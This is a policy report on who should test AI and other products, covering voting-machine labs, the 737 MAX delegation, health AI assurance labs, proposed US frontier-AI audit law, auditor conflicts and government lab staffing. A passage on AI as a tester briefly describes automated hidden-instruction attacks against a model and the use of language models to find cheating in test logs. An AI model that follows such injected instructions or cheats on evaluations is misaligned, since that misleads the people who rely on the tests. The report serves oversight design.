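A government can also write the requirements for a product and leave the testing to private laboratories whose competence it has checked. The CPSC does this for children's bicycle helmets, and some members of Congress want something similar for frontier AI. This approach takes far fewer public employees than running a laboratory like NIOSH's, and the manufacturer usually pays for the testing. The drawback is that the manufacturer often chooses the laboratory too.

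### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency, certifies voting machines without testing them itself. Congress created it in 2002, after the disputed presidential count in Florida, and told it to use accredited laboratories. NIST assesses each laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and some extra requirements for voting equipment, then makes a recommendation to the commission, which votes on accreditation.

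A manufacturer applies for certification of one version of its system, then chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it directly. The laboratory writes a test plan for the commission to approve. It reads the source code, tests the machine's security, checks that disabled voters can use it, and feeds it marked ballots. The commission's staff review the laboratory's report and decide whether to certify. The commission publishes the test plans and reports, so county officials can read what the laboratory did.

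The laboratory also builds the final software from the code it has inspected. Election officials can later check that the software on their own machines matches the certified version by comparing digital fingerprints. A benefits agency could not do this with a chatbot that runs on the vendor's servers, because the agency never holds a copy.

The long-standing accuracy standard for voting systems is at most one error in 500,000 ballot positions, the places on a ballot where a voter can make a mark. By the formula for a test with no failures, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million positions read without an error. Such a large test is practical because the laboratory marks the ballots itself and so already knows the right answers, unlike a laboratory testing with benefit claims.

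Manufacturers have reported paying from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $1 million to get a new system certified. Certification is voluntary under federal law, but most states require it or rely on some part of the federal tests, so a manufacturer that fails loses much of its market.

The market for testing is tiny. In 2024 only two laboratories held the accreditation, Pro V&V in Alabama and SLI Compliance in Colorado, and three manufacturers supplied most of the country's voting machines. Losing one of those customers would noticeably reduce a laboratory's revenue.

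Accreditation has caught some poor work, but late. In 2006 the commission refused to accredit Ciber, a company that had tested much of the country's voting software under an older system, because Ciber could not show that it had done all the required tests. The public learned of this from the *New York Times* in January 2007, two months after a national election. Also in 2007, in addition to the private laboratories' tests, California hired university researchers to attack machines that had already passed federal testing. In every system they examined, the researchers found serious security flaws that the laboratories had missed. California then restricted the machines' use.

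Private testing has not made the certification of voting systems quick. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission adopted new standards in February 2021, but no certified system met them by the November 2024 election. Private laboratories can hire faster than a government, but they still have to wait for someone to write the requirements and for manufacturers to build systems that meet them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

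The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Well over a thousand Boeing employees approved designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, while an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them. Boeing paid their salaries, so in product-safety terms this was first-party testing, though it carried the government's authority.

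The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as development progressed. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not get the full details. Wrong sensor readings caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two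 of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to results that a House committee later published, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees knew more about the aircraft than almost anyone at the FAA, which is the usual argument for delegation, but they also worked under managers who wanted the aircraft finished.

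Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must examine new and critical design features itself before it delegates any decision about them. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but that some remained, notably in how the company set their pay.

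In 2019 the FAA also took back the final check of each new 737 MAX. It returned part of that job in September 2025, and Boeing and the FAA now issue the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA continuously compare the company's findings with its own, a comparison it lacked before the crashes.

### Assurance laboratories for health AI

Most hospitals, like most small agencies, cannot test the AI they buy. In early 2024 the medical journal *JAMA* published a proposal for a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. Its authors included Nigam Shah of Stanford and two federal officials, one from the FDA and one from the office that oversees health records technology. The laboratories would test models on patient data from several hospitals, report how accuracy varied between groups of patients, and help hospitals monitor the models they use. A rural hospital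 could then read a report instead of running its own trial. The proposal also covered software that never goes through FDA review.

The Coalition for Health AI planned to certify testing laboratories. The nonprofit's founders and early members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. Its draft certification rules, published in October 2024, drew on ISO/IEC 17025 and would have required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. The coalition also designed a label summarizing a model's training data, performance and known limits for buyers.

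Critics focused mainly on the membership list. A large hospital system can develop AI, buy it, and hold the patient data needed to test it, so it might judge a competitor's product. In 2024, Republican members of the House objected that large technology companies and hospitals could control the tests that start-ups would have to pass. Start-ups also feared the cost.

The objection about control seems stronger than the one about cost. A start-up that now has to prove itself to every hospital separately might save money with one report that all of them accept. But disclosure would not have done much to protect a start-up from a laboratory run by a rival, because the start-up would know about the conflict and still need the certificate.

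The two federal officials left the government in early 2025, and the new administration opposed the idea. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health and human services, made clear that the department did not want the coalition to act as a regulator. By then the coalition had moved towards writing guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. The national network has not been built as proposed. In 2026 a hospital can hire a private laboratory or ask a vendor for a completed label, but no federal rule requires anyone to use an assurance laboratory.

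### The Great American AI Act

For frontier models, the most developed American plan is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that audit AI developers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models above a certain size would have to hire one.

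These verifiers would mostly examine the company. A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The verifier would check whether the developer had done so and whether the framework was good enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would take place within a year of the law's passage, with another every six months. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted material, though it could impose reasonable security rules. The verifier would report its methods, the limits of the audit and any weaknesses it found. The centre could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident, and a verifier might have to revise an earlier finding if a model turned out to have unexpected abilities.

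The developer would not have to follow the verifier's recommendations, as Transformer points out. It also would not need permission to release a model, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. But verifiers would send their reports to the centre and could refer violations to the federal and state attorneys general, who could then seek fines of up to $1 million a day or ask a court for an injunction. Referral would be compulsory if a catastrophe were imminent, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

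A developer could therefore ignore advice to adopt a new safeguard at less risk than it could break a promise in its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little, so the system's effectiveness would depend heavily on how firmly verifiers criticised weak frameworks. The fine of $1 million a day would also affect companies unevenly. Over a year, it would equal about 73% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion.

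The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The sponsors also want state attorneys general to see the reports so that the federal government is not a single point of failure. The second argument is stronger after June 2026, when a few officials close to the president decided the fate of Anthropic's models. As for agility, private laboratories also test voting machines, and the whole process has been slow.

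The centre would need many more people to supervise the verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, the power to charge fees to verifiers and large developers, and permission to pay experts above the usual government scale. The centre could revoke a licence for a serious loss of independence or for obsolete methods. The audit rules would expire after three years, leaving time for about five rounds of audits, so a new company might hesitate to hire specialists for work that could end so soon.

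The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Transformer reports that this provision left it almost no chance of passing in the present Congress. Obernolte then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsored. He introduced it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

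Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers but has no licensing system for the auditors. Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A California bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for certification failed in 2026.

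### Amodei's outline and its critics

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for stricter rules than these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details.

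| | Great American AI Act draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Private verifiers with a licence from the Commerce Department's centre | Government agencies, private bodies they license, or both |
| What they examine | The developer's framework and whether it follows it | The model, for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks |
| Access | Documents and other necessary information | Evaluators inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" |
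| Who can stop a model | A court, if an attorney general proves a violation | The government, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |

Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Internal use matters because a developer can use a model in its own research months before releasing it to customers. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined procedure, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had lost two products to an unexplained order in June, so it has an obvious interest in that condition, which would also protect its competitors.

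Embedded evaluators could notice things that an audit every six months would miss, such as a safety test that a team quietly dropped. Anthropic has begun working with some. But evaluators who sit beside the staff for months may come to share the staff's point of view, and Boeing's experience shows that their independence depends heavily on who controls their pay.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his view that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also attacked a proposed threshold for safety rules of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading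 models take to train.

This objection weakens as the audit threshold rises. The Great American AI Act draft sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and limits audits to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a start-up that adapts a small model for one customer would not need a verifier. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have the opposite worry, because people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards. A high threshold would address Sacks's objection but leave those models unaudited.

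Other critics want regulation but distrust Amodei, who is asking for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to one of Amodei's earlier essays by asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection supports keeping the companies from setting the pass marks. It is compatible with compulsory testing, which takes some decisions away from the companies.

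### Notified bodies in Europe

The European Union already has a large system of private assessors, called notified bodies. A national authority checks that each one is competent and independent, and manufacturers then choose and pay one to assess products such as medical devices. The EU's AI Act extends the system to some high-risk AI.

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems rather than use a notified body. This includes providers of systems that help to decide on public benefits. If a product already needs a notified body, as many medical devices do, the same body will also assess the AI in it. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits will also need a notified body. For certain biometric systems that the police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority will do the assessment instead.

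These duties have not started, so there is no evidence yet of how well notified bodies judge AI under the Act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

### When the tested firm pays the tester

A laboratory that fails its customers' products may lose those customers. This pressure can bias results even without bribery, since a tester can give the benefit of the doubt on one close call after another and believe each decision was fair.

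Auditors in the carbon credit market have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit hire them. These companies sell credits for emissions they claim to have prevented, for instance by protecting a forest. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), the researcher Cynthia Giles describes it as "potentially fatal" for an auditor to tell a client that a project deserves fewer credits. The registries that supervise the auditors also have a conflict, because they earn fees from credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) reports that marginal reforms are unlikely to restore the market's credibility. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on the design of AI audits, warns that algorithm audits could repeat such failures and that a company may use a confidentiality agreement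 to hide bad findings.

Verra, the largest of the registries, disagrees. It argues in *Beyond the Headlines* that the party seeking certification pays in almost every industry, including food safety and financial audits, and that supervision of the auditor matters more than who pays. Verra has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the tested firm normally pays.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the arrangement can make a difference. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's environmental regulator on 473 industrial plants that were legally required to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. About half the plants continued under the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they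 also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, and 29% of their readings for one major pollutant falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and plants cut their pollution in response. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which had the most effect. It also measured smoke, which a second team can measure again, while a verifier's opinion of a company's safety framework is much harder to prove wrong.

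Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends that carbon markets assign auditors independently. Random assignment for AI would require enough competent verifiers to choose from. If there were only two, as there are for voting machines, each would still depend on the same few companies for its income, and a random draw might send a specialist in biology to audit a model whose main danger was hacking.

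Pooled fees would address verifiers' financial dependence on developers more directly. The Commerce Department's centre could charge every large developer a fee and pay the verifiers itself. The Great American AI Act draft would let the centre charge fees, but developers would still hire their own verifiers. Using federally funded research centres is another way to avoid having developers pay their assessors. When an agency is buying software, the simplest course is for the agency to choose and pay the laboratory, then recover the cost through the contract.

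Liability would make a careless tester pay for the resulting harm. The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and in 2021 a Paris court upheld a finding that TÜV had been negligent. The Great American AI Act draft would instead make verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without immunity, few firms might become verifiers, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes a strong reason to be careful.

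The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess them carefully. This should work best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to set a price, and less well for a catastrophe that has never happened and could cost more than the insurer owns.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's strict liability rules, under which an injured person need not prove negligence, start on December 9, 2026. However, people sue only after they have been harmed, and only if they know about the harm.

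Government spot checks need a small public laboratory even where private laboratories do most of the testing. If the Commerce Department's centre repeated one audit in ten, chosen at random, a verifier that was too lenient with ten clients would have a 65% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated. The centre would have to use different tests from those in the original audit, or it could miss the same fault, as the EPA did with Volkswagen. It would also have to be willing to withdraw a licence, which is harder when there are only two or three verifiers and every large developer has to use one.

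## Staffing and independence compared

Even a public laboratory that only repeats a few private audits needs skilled staff and enough independence to report bad news. The existing cases differ in staffing, independence, what they test and who decides. A dash marks a case with no comparable figure.

| Case | What it tests | Who sets the pass mark | Who can refuse | Who pays | Who sees the result | Staff and budget |
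|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9043 (lapsed) | AI that agencies might buy | Nobody | Only the buyer | Taxpayers | Not specified | $20 billion authorised |
| Agencies under OMB's rules | High-impact uses | Each agency | Each agency | Each agency | Mostly the agency | – |
| NIST face recognition tests | Algorithms | Nobody | Nobody | NIST | Everyone | – |
| Maryland Test Facility | Cameras and software together | DHS, at some rallies | Nobody | DHS | Everyone, often without vendors' names | – |
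| CAISSI | Frontier models | Nobody | Nobody | Taxpayers | Developers and officials, sometimes everyone | $15 million; at most about 55 people |
| UK AISI | Frontier models | Nobody | Nobody | Taxpayers | Developers and ministers, sometimes everyone | £66 million; over 100 technical staff |
| NIOSH | Respirators | Regulation | NIOSH | Makers' fees and taxpayers | Everyone sees approvals | 70 people in Pittsburgh before the 2025 layoffs |
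| Transportation Security Laboratory | Airport scanners | TSA, in secret | TSA, as buyer | Taxpayers | Officials | – |
| EPA | Cars | Regulation | EPA | Mostly makers | EPA and makers | – |
| FDA | Medical software | FDA, by comparison with an older device | FDA | Makers | FDA, with a public summary | – |
| China's internet regulator | Chatbots | National standard | The regulator | Providers | The regulator | – |
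| Voting machine laboratories | Voting systems | Election Assistance Commission | The commission | Manufacturers | Everyone | Two laboratories in 2024 |

None of these bodies both runs its own tests and has the power to keep an AI product off the market. The FDA and the Chinese regulator can refuse a product, but they rely on tests run by the company. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests, so they have to compete for staff with the companies whose models they examine.

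### Pay and the ways round its limits

Most federal professionals are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, which has a top rate of $197,200 in 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Senior scientific posts pay from $151,661 to $228,000, but only agencies with a certified appraisal system can pay more than $209,600, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). Bonuses can raise total pay to a maximum of $292,300 (Federal Register, 2026).

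AI companies pay several times as much as the federal government. Anthropic has advertised a technical job at $500,000 to $850,000 a year, plus equity. Its average employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). That is almost $1.3 million a year, or 6.5 times the top of the General Schedule.

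UK AISI also pays much less than the companies. Its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, says most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $87,000 to $195,000 at October's exchange rate. The top of that range is slightly below the General Schedule's limit, but it is high for the British civil service because a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605.

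Higher pay alone does not explain why UK AISI has more staff than CAISSI. The British institute can offer early access to models, plenty of computing power and a direct line to the prime minister, and it may hire people of any nationality, while CAISSI accepts only US citizens. None of CAISSI's six teams was hiring when NIST last updated its *Careers at CAISSI* page on September 30, 2026, and better pay would not help much while there are no vacancies.

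Agencies have several ways to recruit outside the normal system. Direct-hire authority lets them fill certain scarce jobs without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans, which saves time but does not raise the salary. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, they can also borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits, but not from AI companies. These secondments normally last up to two years and can be extended by up to another two. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends them to CAISSI as a stopgap, along with staff loans from other agencies, but considers them too piecemeal to support even a small version of the centre.

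The largest current hiring effort is the Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring early-career engineers into government for two years. Salaries range from $150,000 to $200,000, according to Fortune (2025). About 500 engineers had started work by November 2026, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Only 10 had started by May. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding was slow. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud authorisation programme, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was on administrative leave for a time as a result.

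Even half the goal is a lot by federal standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 group, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The two-year term is a bigger problem for a laboratory. If an engineer needs six months to learn an agency's rules and systems, a quarter of the term is over before they are fully useful. A House bill would give fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to Newhouse's *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

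The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory run by a contractor. The main advantage of this arrangement is that a contractor can pay market rates, but the government experts who check the contractor's work would still be on the federal pay scale.

### Staff losses at NIST

NIST, the most likely home for a shared laboratory, has shrunk since 2025. In its first dismissals, in March 2025, it cut 73 newer employees, none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Many more people resigned or took voluntary departure schemes. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency had lost more than 700 positions by early 2026. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the face recognition tests, had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

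The losses were part of a wider decline. The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% between 2024 and 2025, more than the 8% drop over the previous 26 years, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Losing staff can slow certification. A NIST programme checks the encryption in commercial products before federal agencies rely on them. Private laboratories do the tests, and NIST reviews their reports. The programme's 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days each, longer than most AI vendors keep a model unchanged. The backlog has shrunk from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but David Hawes, who manages the programme, said this happened "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would otherwise be much shorter.

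### The cost of a 30-person laboratory

IFP's published cost model for CAISSI can also give a rough price for an agency laboratory. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the General Schedule in Washington in 2025, by 1.8 to cover NIST's other operating costs, giving about $350,000 per person. It then adds 10% for further overheads. Outside contracts add another 10% of the resulting total, and computing adds 8%.

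A benefits agency would not need 30 AI engineers. Suppose half the staff are engineers and statisticians, and the other half are caseworkers and support staff who each earn $110,282, the middle of the grade 12 pay range in the Dallas area.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 engineers and statisticians | $350,000 each | $5.25 million |
| 15 caseworkers and support staff | $110,282 × 1.8, or about $198,500 each | $2.98 million |
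| Further overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.82 million |
| Outside contracts | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $0.91 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff costs and overheads | $0.72 million |
| Total | | $10.7 million |

If all 30 were engineers, the total would be $13.6 million. Neither figure includes the cost of fitting out a secure building or paying volunteers for field trials. Computing costs could be much higher if the laboratory tested agents that work for hours on each task.

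Giving a laboratory to each of the 41 agencies that reported AI uses for 2025 would cost about $440 million a year. H.R. 9043's $20 billion would have paid for these laboratories for about 45 years. But separate laboratories would be wasteful, because the agencies reported only 445 high-impact uses in total, so the laboratories would cost almost $1 million a year for each high-impact use.

Three laboratories, at Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security, would cost $32 million and cover 86% of the high-impact uses. The Social Security Administration, which reported only nine such uses, would have no laboratory, even though its decisions affect millions of people. The number of uses is therefore a poor indicator of where testing matters most.

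A single shared laboratory would need more than 30 people. With 15 engineers for 445 uses, each engineer would have less than nine working days per use. A shared laboratory of 90 people would cost $32 million, the same as the three separate ones, but it would cover every agency, test each common model only once, and give each engineer about five weeks per use. Agencies could pay for its work under the Economy Act, which allows one federal agency to buy services from another.

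The shared laboratory would still have to borrow caseworkers, because nobody knows the rules of all 41 agencies. It would also be a single point of failure. When NIOSH stopped approving respirators for six weeks in 2025, there was no second laboratory to take over.

For comparison, IFP estimates that CAISSI needs $26 million a year to carry out a limited version of its present duties and $84 million to carry out all of them. The president's 2027 budget requests $27 million for it. A shared civilian laboratory is therefore affordable by the standards of existing proposals, but it would probably compete with CAISSI for engineers.

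### AI as a tester

AI can already do some of evaluators' work, especially where a computer can check the result. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, an automated system invented attacks tailored to the model. Scoring them took little judgement because the model either followed the attacker's hidden instruction or did not. NIST also uses language models to search test logs for cheating. IFP notes that evaluators otherwise have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning.

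NIST hopes to cut the time it takes to validate encryption from months to days, partly through automation, but Hawes suggested that this could be difficult at current staffing levels. In the past, junior staff read hundreds of pages for each product, many in files that a computer could not search.

Models are less reliable when marking requires judgement. In Scale AI's 2026 chemistry tests, the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. A benefits laboratory would face a similar problem when preparing the correct answers to 3,000 test claims, which would take caseworkers 1,500 hours.

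The laboratory could save much of that time by having two models from different companies decide every claim first. If the models disagreed on 10%, caseworkers would spend 150 hours settling those 300 claims. They would also need to check some of the other 2,700, because both models might make the same mistake. If caseworkers checked 300 of these at random and found no error, the models could still be wrong together on up to 1%. That might be good enough to test a system against a pass mark of 5%, but for a pass mark of 0.1%, caseworkers would have to check most of the agreed claims.

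A laboratory that uses an AI company's model as a marker also becomes dependent on that company. If the company updates the model in June, the laboratory cannot fairly compare July's scores with May's. An open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers would stay the same until the staff changed it. The laboratory should also avoid marking a product with a model from the company that made it, since the two may share blind spots.

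AI will probably reduce the engineers' work more than the caseworkers', and could make a laboratory of 20 people as productive as one of 30. But it cannot decide which errors matter most to claimants, and someone has to take responsibility for the result.

### Dependence on developers for access

UK AISI did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 because Anthropic, at the White House's request, did not provide it. CAISI also relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. A laboratory that depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody asks it to soften a report.

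An agency can avoid most of this problem by requiring access in its contracts, but it is harder to prevent future jobs from influencing its testers. A tester who expects to work for a vendor next year may hesitate to fail that vendor's product. The Tech Force's partners include Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which have promised to consider its fellows for jobs afterwards. Some partners will also nominate managers to take leave and join the government for two years.

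Owning shares in an AI company creates a more direct conflict of interest. The average Anthropic employee will be worth more than $40 million when the company goes public, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026). That wealth could make it easier for former employees to accept a government salary, but a tester who kept the shares would profit from a good test result for the company.

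Federal law already forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own investments or a company with which they are negotiating a job. But officials who break the law may be punished only after they have acted on the conflict. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, negotiated a job with Boeing while handling its contracts and received a nine-month prison sentence in 2004.

A ban on hiring from AI companies would be safer but would exclude many of the best candidates, such as Paul Christiano, who came to CAISSI after working at OpenAI. A better rule would make new staff sell their shares and stay out of tests of their former employer's systems for a year or two. This works well for one engineer among 15 but less well for a director, because a former Anthropic researcher in charge of CAISSI would have to stand aside from some of its most important tests.

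### Dependence on politicians for jobs and money

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns lost the director's job within days, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November. NIST itself also had an acting director in June 2025, Burkhardt, whose presentation that month, *NIST Announcements* (2025), lists six other acting officials, including the chief financial officer and chief counsel.

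A fixed term could protect a director, but only if politicians cannot easily cut it short. By law, NIOSH's director has a six-year term, but the health secretary can end it early. The head of GAO has a 15-year term that only Congress can end early. This has helped GAO to criticise administrations of both parties, but its independence also depends on who is appointed to each new term. In November 2026 Senate Democrats questioned whether the nominee for the next term, Eric Ueland, would be independent of the White House, according to FedScoop.

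Congress can give GAO's head this protection because GAO is part of the legislative branch, but it may not be able to do the same for the head of an executive agency. In 2020 and 2021, the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of two such agencies.

Another safeguard is a founding statute, which CAISI lacks, as the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out. NIOSH has had one since 1970, but the health department still sent layoff notices to about 90% of NIOSH's staff. The law did help some of them. A judge ordered the department to restore NIOSH's health checks for coal miners because Congress had specifically required that service. A law for an AI laboratory should therefore list the tests it must perform, since a general mission to study AI would be much harder to enforce in court.

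Officials can also leave a laboratory open but suppress its findings, as they did at least briefly when they halted CAISSI's public reports in June 2026. Senator Budd's office (2026) asked for the reports to resume, but no law required publication. NIST's face recognition programme has a better record because it routinely publishes every algorithm's results under the developer's name, so officials do not have to decide case by case whether a bad score is too embarrassing to release. A duty to publish within, say, 30 days of a test would have a similar effect. The laboratory could withhold test questions and unrepaired security flaws, but it should have to state that it had done so.

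### Dependence on contractors for tests

The faulty tests in Anthropic's 2026 incidents were all built by one outside partner. A laboratory that buys all its tests from one company may repeat that company's mistake in every result and have nobody able to notice it.

One safeguard is to have one body write the standard and another carry out the test. This has worked fairly well for airport scanners, where TSA writes the standard and another part of DHS does the testing. It worked more slowly for voting machines, where officials refused to accredit Ciber only after the company had tested much of the country's voting software.

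The body that writes the standard needs its own experts, or it will accept whatever the tester reports. NIST's loss of staff is therefore a problem even for a plan that relies on contractors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, critics of federally funded research centres have complained that agencies renew the centres' contracts without enough transparency or comparison with alternatives, and that the centres take on work outside their original purpose. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight, people complained of micromanagement.

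Random repeat tests are probably the best use of a small expert staff. They were among the changes that together greatly reduced false reports in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

### Dependence on an agency that promotes AI

Veterans Affairs wanted its staff to use chatbots and decided that the chatbots did not need the safeguards it applied to a similar note-writing tool. It may have decided this in good faith, but the same leaders were responsible for both adopting the technology and judging its risk. CAISI has a milder version of this problem because the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, made it industry's main point of contact in 2025.

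Congress has dealt with similar conflicts by separating promotion from regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Three Mile Island reactor accident happened only four years after the commission opened. In 1996 Congress also removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties, yet the FAA later delegated too much of the 737 MAX's approval to Boeing. Separation removes an official reason to favour an industry, but the regulator can still lack the staff or the will to oversee it properly.

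A full split would be excessive for a laboratory with 30 people. An agency could keep the laboratory out of the office that buys and promotes AI, give it a separate budget, and send its results to the inspector general and the agency's leaders at the same time. The inspector general at Veterans Affairs found the chatbot problem when the department's managers had not acted on it. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and they depend on politicians too. President Trump dismissed the department's previous inspector general in January 2025.

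A shared laboratory at NIST would have no benefits service of its own to launch, so it would have less reason than the agency to overlook a chatbot's errors. The Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, would still want American AI to sell, and might be unhappy to see a large company's product fail its tests.
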